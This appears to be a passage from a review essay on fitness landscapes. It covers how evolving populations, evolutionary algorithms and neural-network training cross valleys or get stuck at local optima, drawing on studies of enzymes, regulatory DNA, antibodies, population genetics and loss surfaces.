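Papkou's team explained their result by noting that higher peaks have larger basins. Li and Zhang found the same pattern in all six landscapes, with correlations between peak height and basin size ranging from 0.69 to 0.97. The correlation was strongest for the fluorescent protein, yet walks were least successful there.

A correlation shows that higher peaks tend to have larger basins, but not whether those basins are large enough to make up for the greater number of low peaks. If 14 of 100 peaks are high and each attracts twice as many walks as a low peak, the high peaks receive 28 walks for every 86 that go to low peaks, or about 25% of the total. A random landscape behaves roughly this way. A high peak attracts about three times as many walks as a low one in the fluorescent protein landscape, and 19 times as many in the smaller DHFR landscape.

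Overlap between basins weakens the link further, since few walks may end at a peak that shares its basin with many others. In Li and Zhang's simulated landscapes, the share of genotypes that are peaks predicted success far better than the correlation between height and basin size did.

Even the share of genotypes that are peaks is an imperfect guide to success rates across real landscapes. About 0.9% of the fluorescent protein's genotypes are peaks, compared with 1.6% in the full DHFR landscape, but its walks succeeded less than half as often. This may be partly because each of its sites has only two states, but the spike protein's sites also have two states, and its success rate was relatively high.

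### Binding sites in bacterial DNA

Regulatory DNA is a harder case. Proteins that switch genes on or off attach to short stretches of DNA called binding sites, and a mutation in a site can make a protein bind more or less tightly. Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2024), in *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape*, studied a binding site for TetR, a bacterial protein that keeps a tetracycline resistance gene off until the antibiotic is present. They randomised eight letters of the site and placed the variants in front of a gene for a green fluorescent protein, so the more tightly TetR binds, the less the cell glows. They then sorted the cells into 13 classes by brightness and sequenced the DNA from each class.

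The resulting landscape has 2,092 peaks, of which only 58 repress the gene more strongly than the wild-type site. From 73% of the starting genotypes, at least one of 1,000 simulated walks reached one of these 58 peaks, but only 20% of all walks did. The 20% figure describes what a population is likely to do, while the 73% figure makes the landscape seem nearly as easy as DHFR.

*The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, by the same three researchers, reports that evolution reaches high peaks even less often for binding sites of CRP, Fis and IHF, proteins that each regulate many genes. A high peak is again one that gives stronger regulation than a natural reference site.

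| Landscape | High peaks, out of all peaks | Starting points from which any of 1,000 walks succeeded | Walks that ended at a high peak | Walks per high peak, compared with a low peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DHFR (smaller landscape) | 74 of 514 | 79% | 76.5% | 19 times |
| TetR | 58 of 2,092 | 73% | 20% | 9 times |
| CRP | 61 of 2,154 | 28.6% | 10% | 4 times |
| Fis | 172 of 2,312 | 23% | 15% | 2 times |
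| IHF | 199 of 2,453 | 24.5% | 13% | 1.7 times |

The gap between the third and fourth columns is largest for TetR, where the basins of two high peaks share only 17% of their genotypes on average. A population that misses one high peak usually reaches another in DHFR, but usually ends up on a low peak in TetR.

In the CRP landscape, an average genotype has improving paths to roughly 18 of the 61 high peaks. But 1,000 walks typically found only four high peaks, even from starting points where some walks succeeded.

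The CRP, Fis and IHF landscapes have about as many peaks as randomly shuffled versions of themselves, but walks on the real landscapes reached high peaks almost three times as often. The arrangement of strong and weak sites therefore helps evolution reach high peaks, even though it has little effect on the number of peaks. Westmann and colleagues note that binding sites in animals, plants and fungi have much smoother landscapes. About 30% of mutation pairs in TetR show reciprocal sign epistasis, the interaction that can separate two peaks, compared with about 5% in those organisms.

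These figures are uncertain because Westmann and colleagues had usable values for only 27% of the TetR sequences after quality checks. A complete genotype has 24 neighbours, but the average one in their landscape has about eight. A genotype with fewer measured neighbours is more likely to count as a peak, because there are fewer it has to exceed. Around 12% of the measured genotypes are peaks, whereas even a completely random landscape would have only 4% if all the neighbours were present. Some of the 2,092 peaks must therefore be artefacts, and some walks that stopped at them might have continued. The researchers found that the missing sequences are not concentrated among strong or weak sites, which reduces the concern about bias, but the missing neighbours still affect the peak count. The other three landscapes are more complete, at 49% to 66%.

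Measurement noise has a similar effect. When the researchers treated differences within the experimental error as ties, peaks merged into plateaus and the share of successful TetR walks rose to between 25% and 37%. The true rate is therefore probably above 20%, though there is no sign that it is close to DHFR's.

### One mutation that opens the way

DHFR's position 27 suggests that a single site can shape a whole landscape. *Epistatic hotspots organize antibody fitness landscape and boost evolvability* (Schulz, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a clearer example in a human antibody against the coronavirus. The researchers chose ten sites that often mutate in the antibodies of recovered patients and made all 1,024 combinations of the original and mutated states. They displayed the antibodies on the surface of yeast cells and used abundance there as their measure of fitness, because antibodies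 that fold stably are more abundant on the surface.

One mutation, at site 53, changes the effects of nearly all the others, but they have little influence on its effect. Schulz and colleagues call such a site an epistatic hotspot. They held site 53 fixed and simulated adaptive walks over the remaining nine sites. With site 53 in its original state, very few starting genotypes had a usable route to the best antibody. When it was mutated, the landscape had more peaks, but nearly all starting genotypes had a usable route, and about half reached the best antibody more often than not.

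The antibody's high success rate is explained by the order in which populations acquire mutations. The mutation at site 53 gives the largest gain of any single mutation in the original antibody, so populations tend to acquire it early. After that, the other mutations give smaller and smaller gains along a few fairly smooth routes, which mostly lead towards the global peak. The extra peaks lie where they rarely trap populations. For comparison, the team generated 50 model landscapes with the same number of peaks and the same distance from start to optimum, but with every site equally involved in interactions. Simulated populations reached the optimum in only about half of these landscapes, and very few of the landscapes matched the antibody's success rate.

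So the position of the peaks can matter more than their number, at least in this antibody. However, the result depends on a fitted model that included interactions among up to three mutations and treated anything more complex as noise. If some of those more complex interactions were real, leaving them out smoothed the landscape. The effect also disappears when the three-way interactions are left out. The ten mutations had already proved successful in patients, which may have favoured combinations that work well together.

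### Nine letters and one antibiotic

All these landscapes cover a tiny stretch of sequence, and adding sites could make high peaks easier or harder to reach. Li and Zhang point out that peaks that look inaccessible when only a few sites vary often become accessible when very many do. The main difficulty may then be finding a fitter genotype among a huge number of equally fit ones. Papkou's team, however, expect less freedom at sites that depend more strongly on one another, such as those that carry out an enzyme's chemical reaction.

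Computed landscapes give some idea of what happens when many sequences have the same fitness. In *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules*, Goldbach, Martin and Wagner (2026) predicted the folded shape of every possible RNA molecule 12 letters long and gave each shape a random fitness. The 16.8 million sequences fold into only a few dozen shapes, so the landscape consists largely of plateaus. Under the pairing rules of natural RNA, more than 80% of simulated populations found the global peak. This figure isn't directly comparable to those from measured landscapes, because the shapes were predicted and the fitness values invented. But it suggests that treating every small fitness difference as real, as most analyses of measured landscapes do, can make evolution look harder than it is.

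Another limitation is that each landscape was measured in a single environment. Some of DHFR's high peaks would stop being high if the drug changed. Against a chemically modified form of trimethoprim, glutamate at position 27 and threonine at position 26 still protect the bacterium, but arginine at position 28 does not. Populations that had reached equally good peaks under the old drug would then differ in how well they survived the new one. For TetR, even the direction of selection can change. Strong repression helps when tetracycline is absent, because the bacterium avoids making a resistance protein it doesn't need, but it is no advantage where tetracycline is always present. Westmann and colleagues measured repression, and they note that it represents fitness only under suitable conditions.

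The fitness values in these landscapes, or the measurements used in place of fitness, come from experiments, but the walks across them are simulated. Researchers can watch real bacterial populations evolve higher fitness in long-running experiments, but nobody can map their fitness landscapes in full.

Walks that reach a high peak usually do not reach the highest one. In the DHFR simulations, an average of 36% of the walks from a given start ended at the most common peak for that start. The fraction that ended at the global peak cannot be larger, so at most 36% of walks reached it, less than half the proportion that reached a high peak.

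## How populations and evolutionary algorithms cross a valley

The adaptive walks that researchers simulate on measured landscapes end at the first peak they reach, because by definition they never include a harmful step. In real populations, however, a harmful mutation sometimes spreads by luck, and sometimes one of its carriers gains a second mutation that more than makes up for the first. Programmers have built versions of both routes across a valley into search algorithms. Almost any valley can be crossed eventually, so the important question is how long it takes.

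### Losing fitness by chance

A new mutation starts in one individual and usually disappears within a few generations, even if it is helpful. Motoo Kimura calculated the chance that it instead spreads to the whole population, which geneticists call fixation. For a haploid population, in which each of the N individuals has one copy of every gene, the probability is

p_fix = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

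where s is the mutation's effect on fitness, negative if it is harmful. A mutation with no effect has a probability of 1/N.

A mutation that reduces fitness by 1% (s = −0.01) has about a 0.003 chance of fixation in a population of 100, roughly a third of the chance for a neutral mutation. In a population of 1,000, its chance is about 4 in 100 billion. The larger population produces ten times as many mutants, but each is 76 million times less likely to fix.

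The exponent contains the product of N and s, so depth and population size matter equally. In a population of 1,000, raising the fitness disadvantage from 1% to 2% makes fixation another 240 million times less likely. Drift can therefore carry a small population across a shallow valley, but it is useless for a large population or a deep valley. The formula also leaves out a risk to small populations. Srivastava and colleagues note that a population whose size depends on its fitness may die out in the valley.

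### Stochastic tunnelling

A large population can cross a valley without losing much average fitness. Harmful mutants keep appearing, and each leaves a few descendants before its line dies out. If one of those descendants gains the second mutation, the double mutant can spread without the single mutant ever becoming common. This process is called stochastic tunnelling. Iwasa, Michor and Nowak analysed it in *Stochastic tunnels in evolutionary dynamics* (2004) as a model of how cells accumulate mutations on the way to cancer.

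The rate follows from counting individuals. A population of N produces Nu₁ single mutants per generation, where u₁ is the rate of the first mutation. If the mutation costs δ, a mutant's line shrinks by a factor of 1 − δ each generation, so it contains 1/δ individuals on average over its whole existence. Each has a chance u₂ of producing a double mutant, which reaches fixation with probability p₂. Multiplying these gives

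tunnelling rate ≈ N u₁ u₂ p₂ / δ

The approximation holds if the intermediate is clearly harmful and the double mutant is rare until it succeeds.

To compare the two routes, let p_v be the chance that one single mutant's line produces a successful double mutant before it dies out, which here is about u₂p₂/δ. Tunnelling becomes the main route once p_v exceeds the single mutant's own chance of fixation. Solving Kimura's formula for N gives the threshold in *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*:

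N > (1/2δ) ln[1 + (e^(2δ) − 1)/p_v]

Suppose the single mutant is 1% less fit than the original, the double mutant is 10% fitter than the original, and each mutation occurs once in a million births. The threshold is then about 350 individuals.

| Population size | Average wait for a single mutant that reaches fixation | Average wait for a successful double mutant by tunnelling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.2 million generations | 550 million generations |
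| 350 | 155 million | 158 million |
| 1,000 | 24 trillion | 55 million |
| 1,000,000 | effectively forever | 55,000 |

After the single mutant fixes, the population still needs the second mutation, but that takes comparatively little time. With both routes open, a population of about 450 takes longest to cross the valley, more than 100 million generations, because it is too big for drift to help much and too small to produce many double mutants.

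Depth matters far less for tunnelling than for drift. Doubling the single mutant's fitness disadvantage only halves the rate. Width matters much more. If the population must pass through two harmful genotypes instead of one, the rate along that route is multiplied by a further u/δ, which makes it 10,000 times lower in this example. A population of a million would then wait about 550 million generations instead of 55,000. Srivastava and colleagues credit Daniel Weinreich and Lin Chao with calculating, in 2005, the critical population size for a single intermediate, and Daniel Weissman and colleagues with showing, in 2009, that wider valleys also have a critical size.

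If the intermediate is neutral, tunnelling is faster still. A neutral line has a chance of about 1/k of growing to k individuals, and a line that does will contain on the order of k² individuals over its existence. It therefore needs to reach only about 1/√u₂ individuals to have a good chance of producing a double mutant, and it reaches that size with probability about √u₂. The theorem for this case in *Tunneling in Spatial Moran Models* requires N to be well above 1/√u₂ and well below 1/u₁, which are a thousand and a million at the mutation rates above.

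Populations cross valleys faster when mutations come in bursts, because a lineage that has just gained one mutation is more likely to gain another before it dies out. If all mutations occur during a fraction 1/k of the time, at k times the usual rate, *Punctuated mutagenesis promotes multi-step evolutionary adaptation in human cancers* gives a k-fold speed-up for two-step changes when mutations are very rare. The speed-up was only 1.15-fold in one of its examples, where the intermediate was not harmful. In simulations from *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism*, crossing was also faster when genetically identical individuals differed in fitness for several generations, because these differences weakened selection against the intermediate.

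*The dynamics of alternative pathways to compensatory substitution* points out that the simple formula treats the double mutant's chance of success as independent of what else is in the population. This assumption may be safe only when the double mutant is exceptionally fit. A double mutant that merely restores the original fitness, for example, has an advantage over single mutants but not over ordinary individuals, so its chance of success depends on how common each type is.

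### Why sex can hold a population at a peak

Recombination speeds up the climb to a nearby peak, because helpful mutations that arise in different individuals can end up in the same offspring instead of competing. Biologists call this the Fisher–Muller effect.

Recombination makes it harder for a population at the peak to escape. In the two-locus trap, a rare double mutant with a 10% advantage could spread only if recombination separated its two mutations in fewer than about 9% of offspring. Sexual populations can therefore still tunnel when the two mutations are close together on a chromosome, as they usually are when both lie in one gene.

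A little recombination may even help a population cross the valley. In the numerical example, if each single mutation reduces fitness by 1%, each kind of single mutant makes up about one in 10,000 of the population. If recombination separates the two genes in 5% of offspring, mating between the two kinds produces double mutants more than twice as often as mutation does. Each double mutant is about half as likely to succeed, but the population still crosses roughly 1.7 times as fast as it would without sex. If recombination separates the genes in more than 9% of offspring, it produces still more double mutants but then breaks up nearly all of them.

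This result assumes that any individual can mate with any other. In simulations in *Evolution at ‘Sutures’ and ‘Centers’*, populations that mated at random across their whole range were usually fitter at first, but populations that mated locally overtook them, by a margin that grew with the rate of recombination. Local mating lets populations in different areas settle on different peaks. Where two such areas meet, recombination between the two peak genotypes produces genotypes that would almost never arise in a well-mixed population.

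### Wright's shifting balance

Wright's shifting balance theory also relies on subdivision. In its three phases, a small local population crosses a valley by genetic drift, selection moves it up the far side, and migration spreads the fitter population's genes.

The first two phases can work quickly if the valley is shallow. With the fitness losses and mutation rates used above, a single population of 10,000 individuals crosses by tunnelling after about 5.5 million generations. If the population is divided into 100 isolated groups of 100, the first group crosses after roughly 65,000 generations, including the wait for the second mutation. With ten groups of 1,000, the wait is again about 5.5 million generations, because each group is already too large for drift to carry it across the valley.

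Bitbol and Schwab (2014), in *Quantifying the Role of Population Subdivision in Evolution on Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, found the same requirement in a more complete model that includes migration. Subdivision speeds up crossing significantly only if the single mutant normally reaches fixation within an isolated group before the double mutant appears. Their model also needs no environmental differences or special geography. However, their populations are asexual, which makes Wright's third phase much easier because a migrant's descendants inherit the whole beneficial combination of mutations.

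In a sexual species, migrants from the fitter group mate with residents and have offspring in the valley, so the valley that made drift necessary is also a barrier to the spread of the new combination. Coyne, Barton and Turelli raised this as one of their main objections in 1997. They accepted that the first two phases can happen, but argued that populations often move between peaks without drift, for instance when the environment changes. They also found few observations in nature that the full three-phase process explains better than ordinary selection in large populations, and no sign that artificial selection works better in subdivided populations.

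Michael Wade and Charles Goodnight replied in 1998 that the critics had underestimated population structure. Field studies show that local populations of many species regularly die out and that migrants start new ones, so small groups and chance differences between them are common. Besides pushing groups downhill, drift can change which mutations are helpful. If it makes one mutation common in a group, a second mutation that was harmful elsewhere may become helpful there, and selection can then favor it. Wade and Goodnight also cited laboratory experiments in which selection between whole groups produced a strong response.

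Coyne and his colleagues answered in 2000 and did not change their conclusion. The reply makes a good case that subdivision affects evolution, but that is a weaker claim than Wright's. Nobody has followed an adaptation in nature through all three phases. Doing so would be very hard, because researchers would have to identify the valley and rule out alternative explanations.

### When smaller populations climb higher

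Population size also affects which peak a population reaches before it has any valley to cross. A very large asexual population contains nearly every possible single mutant at once, and the fittest usually takes over, so the population climbs almost like a greedy walk and can end on the same mediocre peak every time. A smaller population must take whichever helpful mutation happens to arise, so its routes vary more.

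Handel and Rozen (2009), in *The impact of population size on the evolution of asexual microbes*, simulated bacteria that repeatedly multiplied and were then diluted back to 100, 10,000 or 1 million cells. They ran each population size 100 times on each of 50 completely rugged landscapes. The medium populations ended fitter than the large ones in about 22% of runs, ranging from 2% to 54% across landscapes. The smallest populations almost never beat the large ones and were still gaining fitness when the runs ended, with an average of 29 out of 50 possible mutations still beneficial. On nearly smooth landscapes, the medium populations lost their advantage.

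A large population thus still had the advantage on most of these landscapes. However, Srivastava and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Servajean and Bitbol started populations at random genotypes and recorded the first peak each one reached. The average fitness of that peak was often highest at an intermediate population size.

On a measured fitness landscape of eight mutations in the mould *Aspergillus niger*, Ivan Szendro and colleagues found that populations followed more predictable routes as their size increased, but less predictable ones when they became very large. So many double mutants then arose that chance again determined which valley the population crossed. Tunnelling also gets harder as fitness increases. In a 2019 model with many loci, populations took longer and longer to move from one peak to the next, and their fitness rose only with the logarithm of time.

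### Waiting for one large jump

Computer scientists can calculate crossing times for landscapes they design. Their simplest model is the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, named for its one parent and one offspring. It starts with a random string of n bits. At each trial it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/n, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores at least as well. The algorithm is elitist, meaning that it never replaces its best solution with a worse one.

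The standard test of valley width is the function Jump, defined in Opris and Antipov (2026), *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms*. With 100 bits and a gap of three, the score rises with the number of ones until a string has 97 of them and scores 100. Strings with 98 and 99 ones score only 2 and 1, while the string of all ones scores 103. An elitist search therefore climbs to 97 ones and must then flip the three remaining zeros in a single trial, without changing anything else. For a gap of k, this has probability

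(1/n)^k (1 − 1/n)^(n−k)

so the average wait is about e × n^k trials. With 100 bits, it is about 2.7 million trials for k = 3 and 26 billion for k = 5. The depth of the valley makes no difference, because the search never enters it.

Flipping more bits shortens the wait to cross the valley but slows ordinary climbing, since most extra flips do damage. A heavy-tailed mutation rate is a compromise in which the algorithm draws a new average number of flips at each trial, usually small but occasionally large. In the table, the probability of drawing an average of a flips, for a between 1 and 50, is proportional to a^(−1.5).

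| Average number of bits flipped, out of 100 | Trials to fix one last wrong bit | Trials for a 3-bit jump | Trials for a 5-bit jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 270 | 2.7 million | 26 billion |
| 5 | 3,200 | 1.2 million | 420 million |
| Heavy-tailed | 460 | 1.7 million | 1.8 billion |

With the heavy-tailed rule, the five-bit jump happens 14 times as fast as with the standard rate, and the last small improvement takes less than twice as long. The rule also doesn't require knowing the valley's width in advance.

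### What convergence with probability one means

Günter Rudolph proved in 1994 that a genetic algorithm which always keeps its best solution converges to the global optimum with probability one. The (1+1) algorithm illustrates why. Mutation can turn any string into any other, and even the least likely change, flipping all n bits, has probability n^(−n). Each trial therefore has at least that chance of reaching the optimum from any string. This makes the probability of never finding the optimum zero, and the algorithm keeps it once found.

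The same argument gives a worst-case average wait of n^n trials, and some problems do take about this long. If the score rises with the number of zeros, except that the string of all ones is best, the search normally climbs to all zeros and must then flip every bit at once. With 100 bits, that flip takes 10^200 trials on average. There are about 10^30 strings of that length, so checking them all would take far fewer trials. The theorem guarantees that the algorithm has no permanent traps, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of the wait.

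### Accepting worse solutions

The Metropolis algorithm instead moves down into the valley. It changes one bit at a time and always accepts a result that is at least as good. It accepts a loss of δ with probability e^(−δ/T), where T is a setting called the temperature. Simulated annealing is the same method with a temperature that falls over time. The chance of accepting a loss shrinks exponentially with its size, so the valley's depth is the main obstacle. On Jump, where the valley is nearly as deep as the whole climb, the method needs exponential time.

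The Metropolis algorithm should do better on Cliff, whose valley is shallow and slopes up towards the optimum. Suppose a 100-bit string's score equals its number of ones up to 90. A string with 91 ones scores only 87, and each additional one raises the score by 1. To cross the valley, the Metropolis algorithm has to accept just one loss, of 3. From 90 ones, an elitist search has to flip five of the ten remaining zeros in a single trial to reach a better string.

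Yet elitist search is faster than the Metropolis algorithm on most Cliff functions, as Doerr, El Ghazi El Houssaini and colleagues proved in *How Well Does the Metropolis Algorithm Cope With Local Optima?* (2023). A temperature high enough to make the drop easy would also make the algorithm accept too many harmful flips as it climbs. At 99 ones, 99 of the 100 possible flips are harmful, so the algorithm must reject nearly all losses of 1, and it accepts a loss of 3 even less often. After the drop, 91 of the 100 possible flips lead back up the cliff.

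With the best settings for each method, the running times of the Metropolis algorithm and the elitist search differ by at most a constant factor if the drop is a whole number, and the Metropolis algorithm may be slightly faster. Otherwise, the elitist search is faster by a factor that grows with the length of the string relative to the distance from the cliff to the optimum. In experiments with 150 bits and a drop of 3, the Metropolis algorithm was clearly slower than every elitist method tested, although the theory allows it a small advantage in this case.

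Climbing and crossing conflict in a similar way under natural selection. *First Steps Towards a Runtime Comparison of Natural and Artificial Evolution* (Paixão, Sudholt and colleagues, 2015) replaces the elitist rule with Kimura's fixation probability, so that each trial represents a new mutation in a population of size N. On a function that counts the ones in a string of n bits, the model climbs efficiently if N times the strength of selection is at least ½ ln(11n). If that product is below ½ ln n by any constant factor, the search takes exponential time, because harmful changes near the top outnumber helpful ones and too many of them spread.

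Just above the threshold, the model crosses wide cliffs faster than the elitist (1+1) algorithm, by a factor that grows exponentially with the cliff width d. This speedup does not make crossing them practical, because the (1+1) algorithm takes time of order n^d.

DeceivingLeadingBlocks, or DLB, favours the Metropolis algorithm much more clearly. It divides the string into pairs of bits and scores them from left to right. Each leading 11 pair scores 2. The first pair that isn't 11 scores 1 if it is 00 and 0 if it is 01 or 10, and later pairs don't count. A 00 there is a small copy of the two-locus trap, because changing either bit alone lowers the score and both must change to raise it.

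An elitist search has to flip both bits together, which takes on the order of n² trials for each trap. With up to n/2 pairs to correct, the total is on the order of n³. *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (Wang, Zheng and Doerr, 2021) proved that no elitist method with one parent and one offspring can improve on this order if it treats all bit positions alike. The paper also proved that the Metropolis algorithm needs only on the order of n² trials. In the paper's experiments, Metropolis performed best of all the methods at reasonable problem sizes.

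A high temperature does less damage on DLB than on Cliff. On DLB, entering the trap's valley lowers the score by 1, while breaking a finished pair lowers it by at least 2, and by more the further left the pair is. The algorithm can therefore accept small losses often without undoing much of its earlier work. On Cliff, every bit flip changes the score by the same amount except at the drop, so a temperature high enough to accept the drop also lets the search slide back down the slope. Which method is faster depends on how much mistakes elsewhere on the landscape lower the score, as well as on the valley's depth and width.

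### Combining different solutions

A population of strings can cross the valley in a third way, by crossover, in which a new string takes each bit from one of two parents at random. Suppose two parents on Jump each have k zeros, with none in the same place. They differ at 2k positions, and a child is all ones if it inherits a one at each of them. The chance is 1 in 4^k, or 1 in 1,024 for k = 5. Such parents need about 2,800 attempts, allowing for the mutation that usually follows crossover, compared with 26 billion for mutation alone.

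Such different parents are hard to obtain. Once a population has reached the local optima, copies of a few strings tend to take over, and crossover between identical parents changes nothing. Early proofs that crossover helps on Jump assumed that it happened extremely rarely, so that mutation had time to make the population diverse. For algorithms that use crossover at ordinary rates and have no special method for preserving diversity, the best proven upper bound is still roughly n^(k−1), an improvement by a factor of about n over mutation alone.

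Opris and Antipov changed only how parents are chosen. Their algorithm regularly crosses the two most different strings in the population, and it reaches the optimum of Jump in an expected time of order k 4^k n log n if the population is large enough. Crossover helps to maintain diversity here, although most earlier proofs treated it as a threat to diversity. Mutation occasionally produces a pair of strings further apart than any before, and crossover then creates more pairs at that distance, so the population is unlikely to lose the added diversity.

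This mechanism depends on Jump having many equally good local optima, all at the same distance from the global one. With 100 bits and a gap of five, there are about 75 million of them, and the population can spread out over them without losing fitness. A population on a single isolated peak, like the double mutant's sexual ancestors, has no different solutions to combine.

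## Whether neural-network losses have bad local minima

Computer scientists know where the valleys in Jump and Cliff are because they designed them. A neural network's structure and data determine its loss surface, which has far too many dimensions to map. SGD often trains large networks well, which led many researchers to argue that bad local minima are rare or absent. Others have proved that such minima exist, and in some small networks most training runs end in one. The two sides often study different losses or kinds of network, so many of their results are compatible.

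### Three targets of training

Suppose a hospital uses 10,000 chest X-rays to train a network to detect pneumonia. Success could mean any of three things:

- **Lowest training loss:** the smallest average error on those 10,000 images. Theorists also call this loss the empirical risk.
- **Lowest true risk:** the smallest expected error on all the images that the same source could produce.
- **The behaviour the designer wanted:** detecting pneumonia in any patient.

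A network that memorised the 10,000 images and guessed on all others would have zero training loss but a high true risk. A network with the lowest true risk on this hospital's images could still rely on marks left by the scanner that the hospital uses for its sickest patients. It would then fail at another hospital.

Dereich, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical analysis of the gradients in deep learning*, write both training loss and true risk as a weighted sum of errors over examples. The sum is the training loss when all the weight is on a finite list of examples, and the true risk when the weights follow the whole data distribution. The two functions can still have different minima, so a theorem about one need not hold for the other. Neither kind of theorem covers the behaviour the designer wanted, because the loss is only a proxy for it.

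### Why researchers expected saddles

At a typical minimum of a smooth loss, the gradient is zero and the surface curves upward in every direction. With *d* parameters, this means that all *d* eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, are positive. If each eigenvalue's sign were an independent coin flip, a point of zero gradient would be a minimum with probability 2^−d. For 100 parameters that is about one in 10^30, and nearly all the other points of zero gradient would be saddles. Fisher made much the same argument about genotypes, and both arguments fail because the conditions are not independent.

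The eigenvalues of a random matrix tend to spread apart, which makes minima even rarer. David Dean and Satya Majumdar calculated in 2006 that the chance of a large random symmetric matrix having only positive eigenvalues falls roughly as e^(−0.27d²), much faster than 2^−d.

The other reason is that the signs depend on how high the point is. Physicists study this with Gaussian random fields, random surfaces whose heights at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. If such a surface has the same statistics everywhere, then in any direction

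average curvature at height u = −u × (variance of the slope) / (variance of the height)

where u is measured from the surface's average height. Low points therefore tend to curve upward in all directions at once, and high points downward.

As a simplified example, suppose a surface has 1,000 parameters, and each curvature is positive with probability 50% at average height but 99.99% at a low height. If the signs are independent at a given height, the chance that a point of zero gradient is a minimum is about 10^−301 at average height and 90% at the low height.

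In *The statistics of critical points of Gaussian fields on large-dimensional spaces* (2007), Alan Bray and David Dean calculated how many zero-gradient points a high-dimensional Gaussian field has on average at each height and with each number of downward directions. According to *Multivariable CLT for critical points* (2024), there is a range of heights in which almost all zero-gradient points are minima. If a network's loss behaved like this, a search that stopped at a local minimum would usually reach a loss close to the lowest possible. Local peaks on a House-of-Cards landscape are usually high for a similar reason.

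Yann Dauphin and colleagues applied the argument to neural networks in 2014. They located zero-gradient points in small networks trained on shrunken images and found that the points with higher error had a larger share of downward directions. They concluded that saddles were a greater obstacle to training than bad minima.

Even random surfaces do not always have this structure. Azaïs and Delmas (2025), in *Landscape k-complexity of isotropic centered Gaussian fields*, found three regimes, depending on how fast the volume of the region searched grows with the number of dimensions. Minima and the various kinds of saddle form layers at different heights in only one regime. In another, they all become exponentially numerous above the same height, so height distinguishes minima from saddles much less well. One type of field has only two of these regimes. A neural network's loss is also not a Gaussian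 field, since the same parameters affect the output on every example. Bray and Dean's calculation therefore makes the optimistic picture plausible, but Dauphin's measurements on small networks are more direct evidence.

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, review proofs that SGD with a suitably shrinking learning rate avoids saddle points with probability one, apart from degenerate cases. With a constant learning rate, SGD never settles but spends most of its time near points of zero gradient. As they point out, such results guarantee at best a local minimum, which may not be a good one.

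### Networks for which theorists can rule out traps

For some networks, theorists have proved that there are no bad minima. In 2016 Kenji Kawaguchi proved, under mild conditions on the data, that deep linear networks trained on squared error have none. A linear network multiplies its input by one matrix after another, with nothing nonlinear in between. The smallest example has two parameters, a and b, and should learn to multiply its input by 1. With a typical input of size 1, its loss is

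L = (1 − ab)²

The gradient is zero only at points where ab = 1, which are optimal, and at a = b = 0, which is a saddle because increasing both parameters together lowers the loss.

With a third layer the loss is (1 − abc)². The origin is still not a minimum, but all the second derivatives there are zero, so the curvature doesn't show which direction lowers the loss. Kawaguchi showed that deeper linear networks can have saddles of this kind. The theorem's main limitation is that a linear network can only compute linear functions, however many layers it has. Practical networks need nonlinear steps, which can introduce traps.

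Very wide networks avoid traps for a different reason. Let eᵢ be the network's error on example i, and let gᵢ be the gradient of its output on that example. For squared error, the gradient of the training loss is proportional to

e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + … + e_M g_M

If no gᵢ is a combination of the others, this sum is zero only when every error is zero, so the training loss has no stationary point except a perfect fit. The condition requires at least as many parameters as examples. Convergence proofs for wide networks typically show that it holds at a random starting point and that training moves the parameters too little to break it.

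Azizian and colleagues report that these proofs typically require either a starting distribution adapted to the network's structure or a width that grows with the square of the number of examples (linearly for infinitely deep networks). If the width had to equal that square, 60,000 examples would require layers of 3.6 billion neurons. Networks may work well at much smaller widths, but these theorems would not explain why. The theorems also guarantee only a low training loss. A network wide enough to fit any labels can fit wrong ones perfectly, so its true risk may remain high.

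### Small networks that get stuck

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, showed that traps can be common even when a perfect solution exists and data are unlimited. They studied networks made of rectified linear units (ReLUs), each of which outputs its weighted input if that is positive and zero otherwise:

output = max(0, w₁·x) + max(0, w₂·x) + … + max(0, w_n·x)

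The correct answers came from a fixed target network of the same form, with *k* neurons whose weight vectors are all at right angles to each other. The inputs followed a normal distribution, and the researchers calculated the expected squared error exactly, so their loss is the true risk. A learner with *n* = *k* neurons can reach zero loss by copying the target's weights.

The researchers ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts for each network size. They stopped each run when its gradient was almost zero, then used a computer-assisted proof to check that a local minimum lay nearby. The proof combined an upper limit on the gradient with lower limits on the curvature and the loss. Every confirmed minimum was within about two millionths of the point where the run stopped.

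| Neurons in the target | Runs that ended in a bad minimum, learner of the same size | Same, learner with one extra neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

At 20 neurons, 94% of the runs failed. That learner has 400 parameters, so by the coin-flip argument, any point of zero gradient would have about a 10^−120 chance of being a minimum. Safran and Shamir proved that the minima persist however many input dimensions are added, and that in high dimensions they exist for nearly all randomly chosen targets of these sizes.

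The simplest trap they found has six neurons and resembles the two-locus trap in genetics. Five of the learner's neurons each nearly match one target neuron but lean slightly towards the sixth target. The learner's remaining neuron points away from the target it should match. Reversing it would lower the loss only if the other five stopped compensating for it, but a small change in any of them raises the loss.

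Networks trapped in these minima have removed nearly all the avoidable error. With 20 neurons, the average loss at these minima is 0.033, compared with about 3.4 for always giving the average answer, a reduction of about 99%. With 6 neurons, the reduction is about 98%. However, the absolute loss at these minima increases with network size, from about 0.022 with 10 neurons to 0.033 with 20.

### What extra neurons do

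Safran and Shamir found no bad minima when the learner had at least two more neurons than the target, but they tested only learners with up to 20 neurons. *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2022) explains part of this pattern by proving that adding two neurons turns all the minima in several infinite families of symmetric bad minima into saddles, without creating new bad minima. For one family, a single extra neuron is enough. The additional parameters provide a path to lower loss that the smaller network lacked, much as a third mutation can open a route around a two-locus trap.

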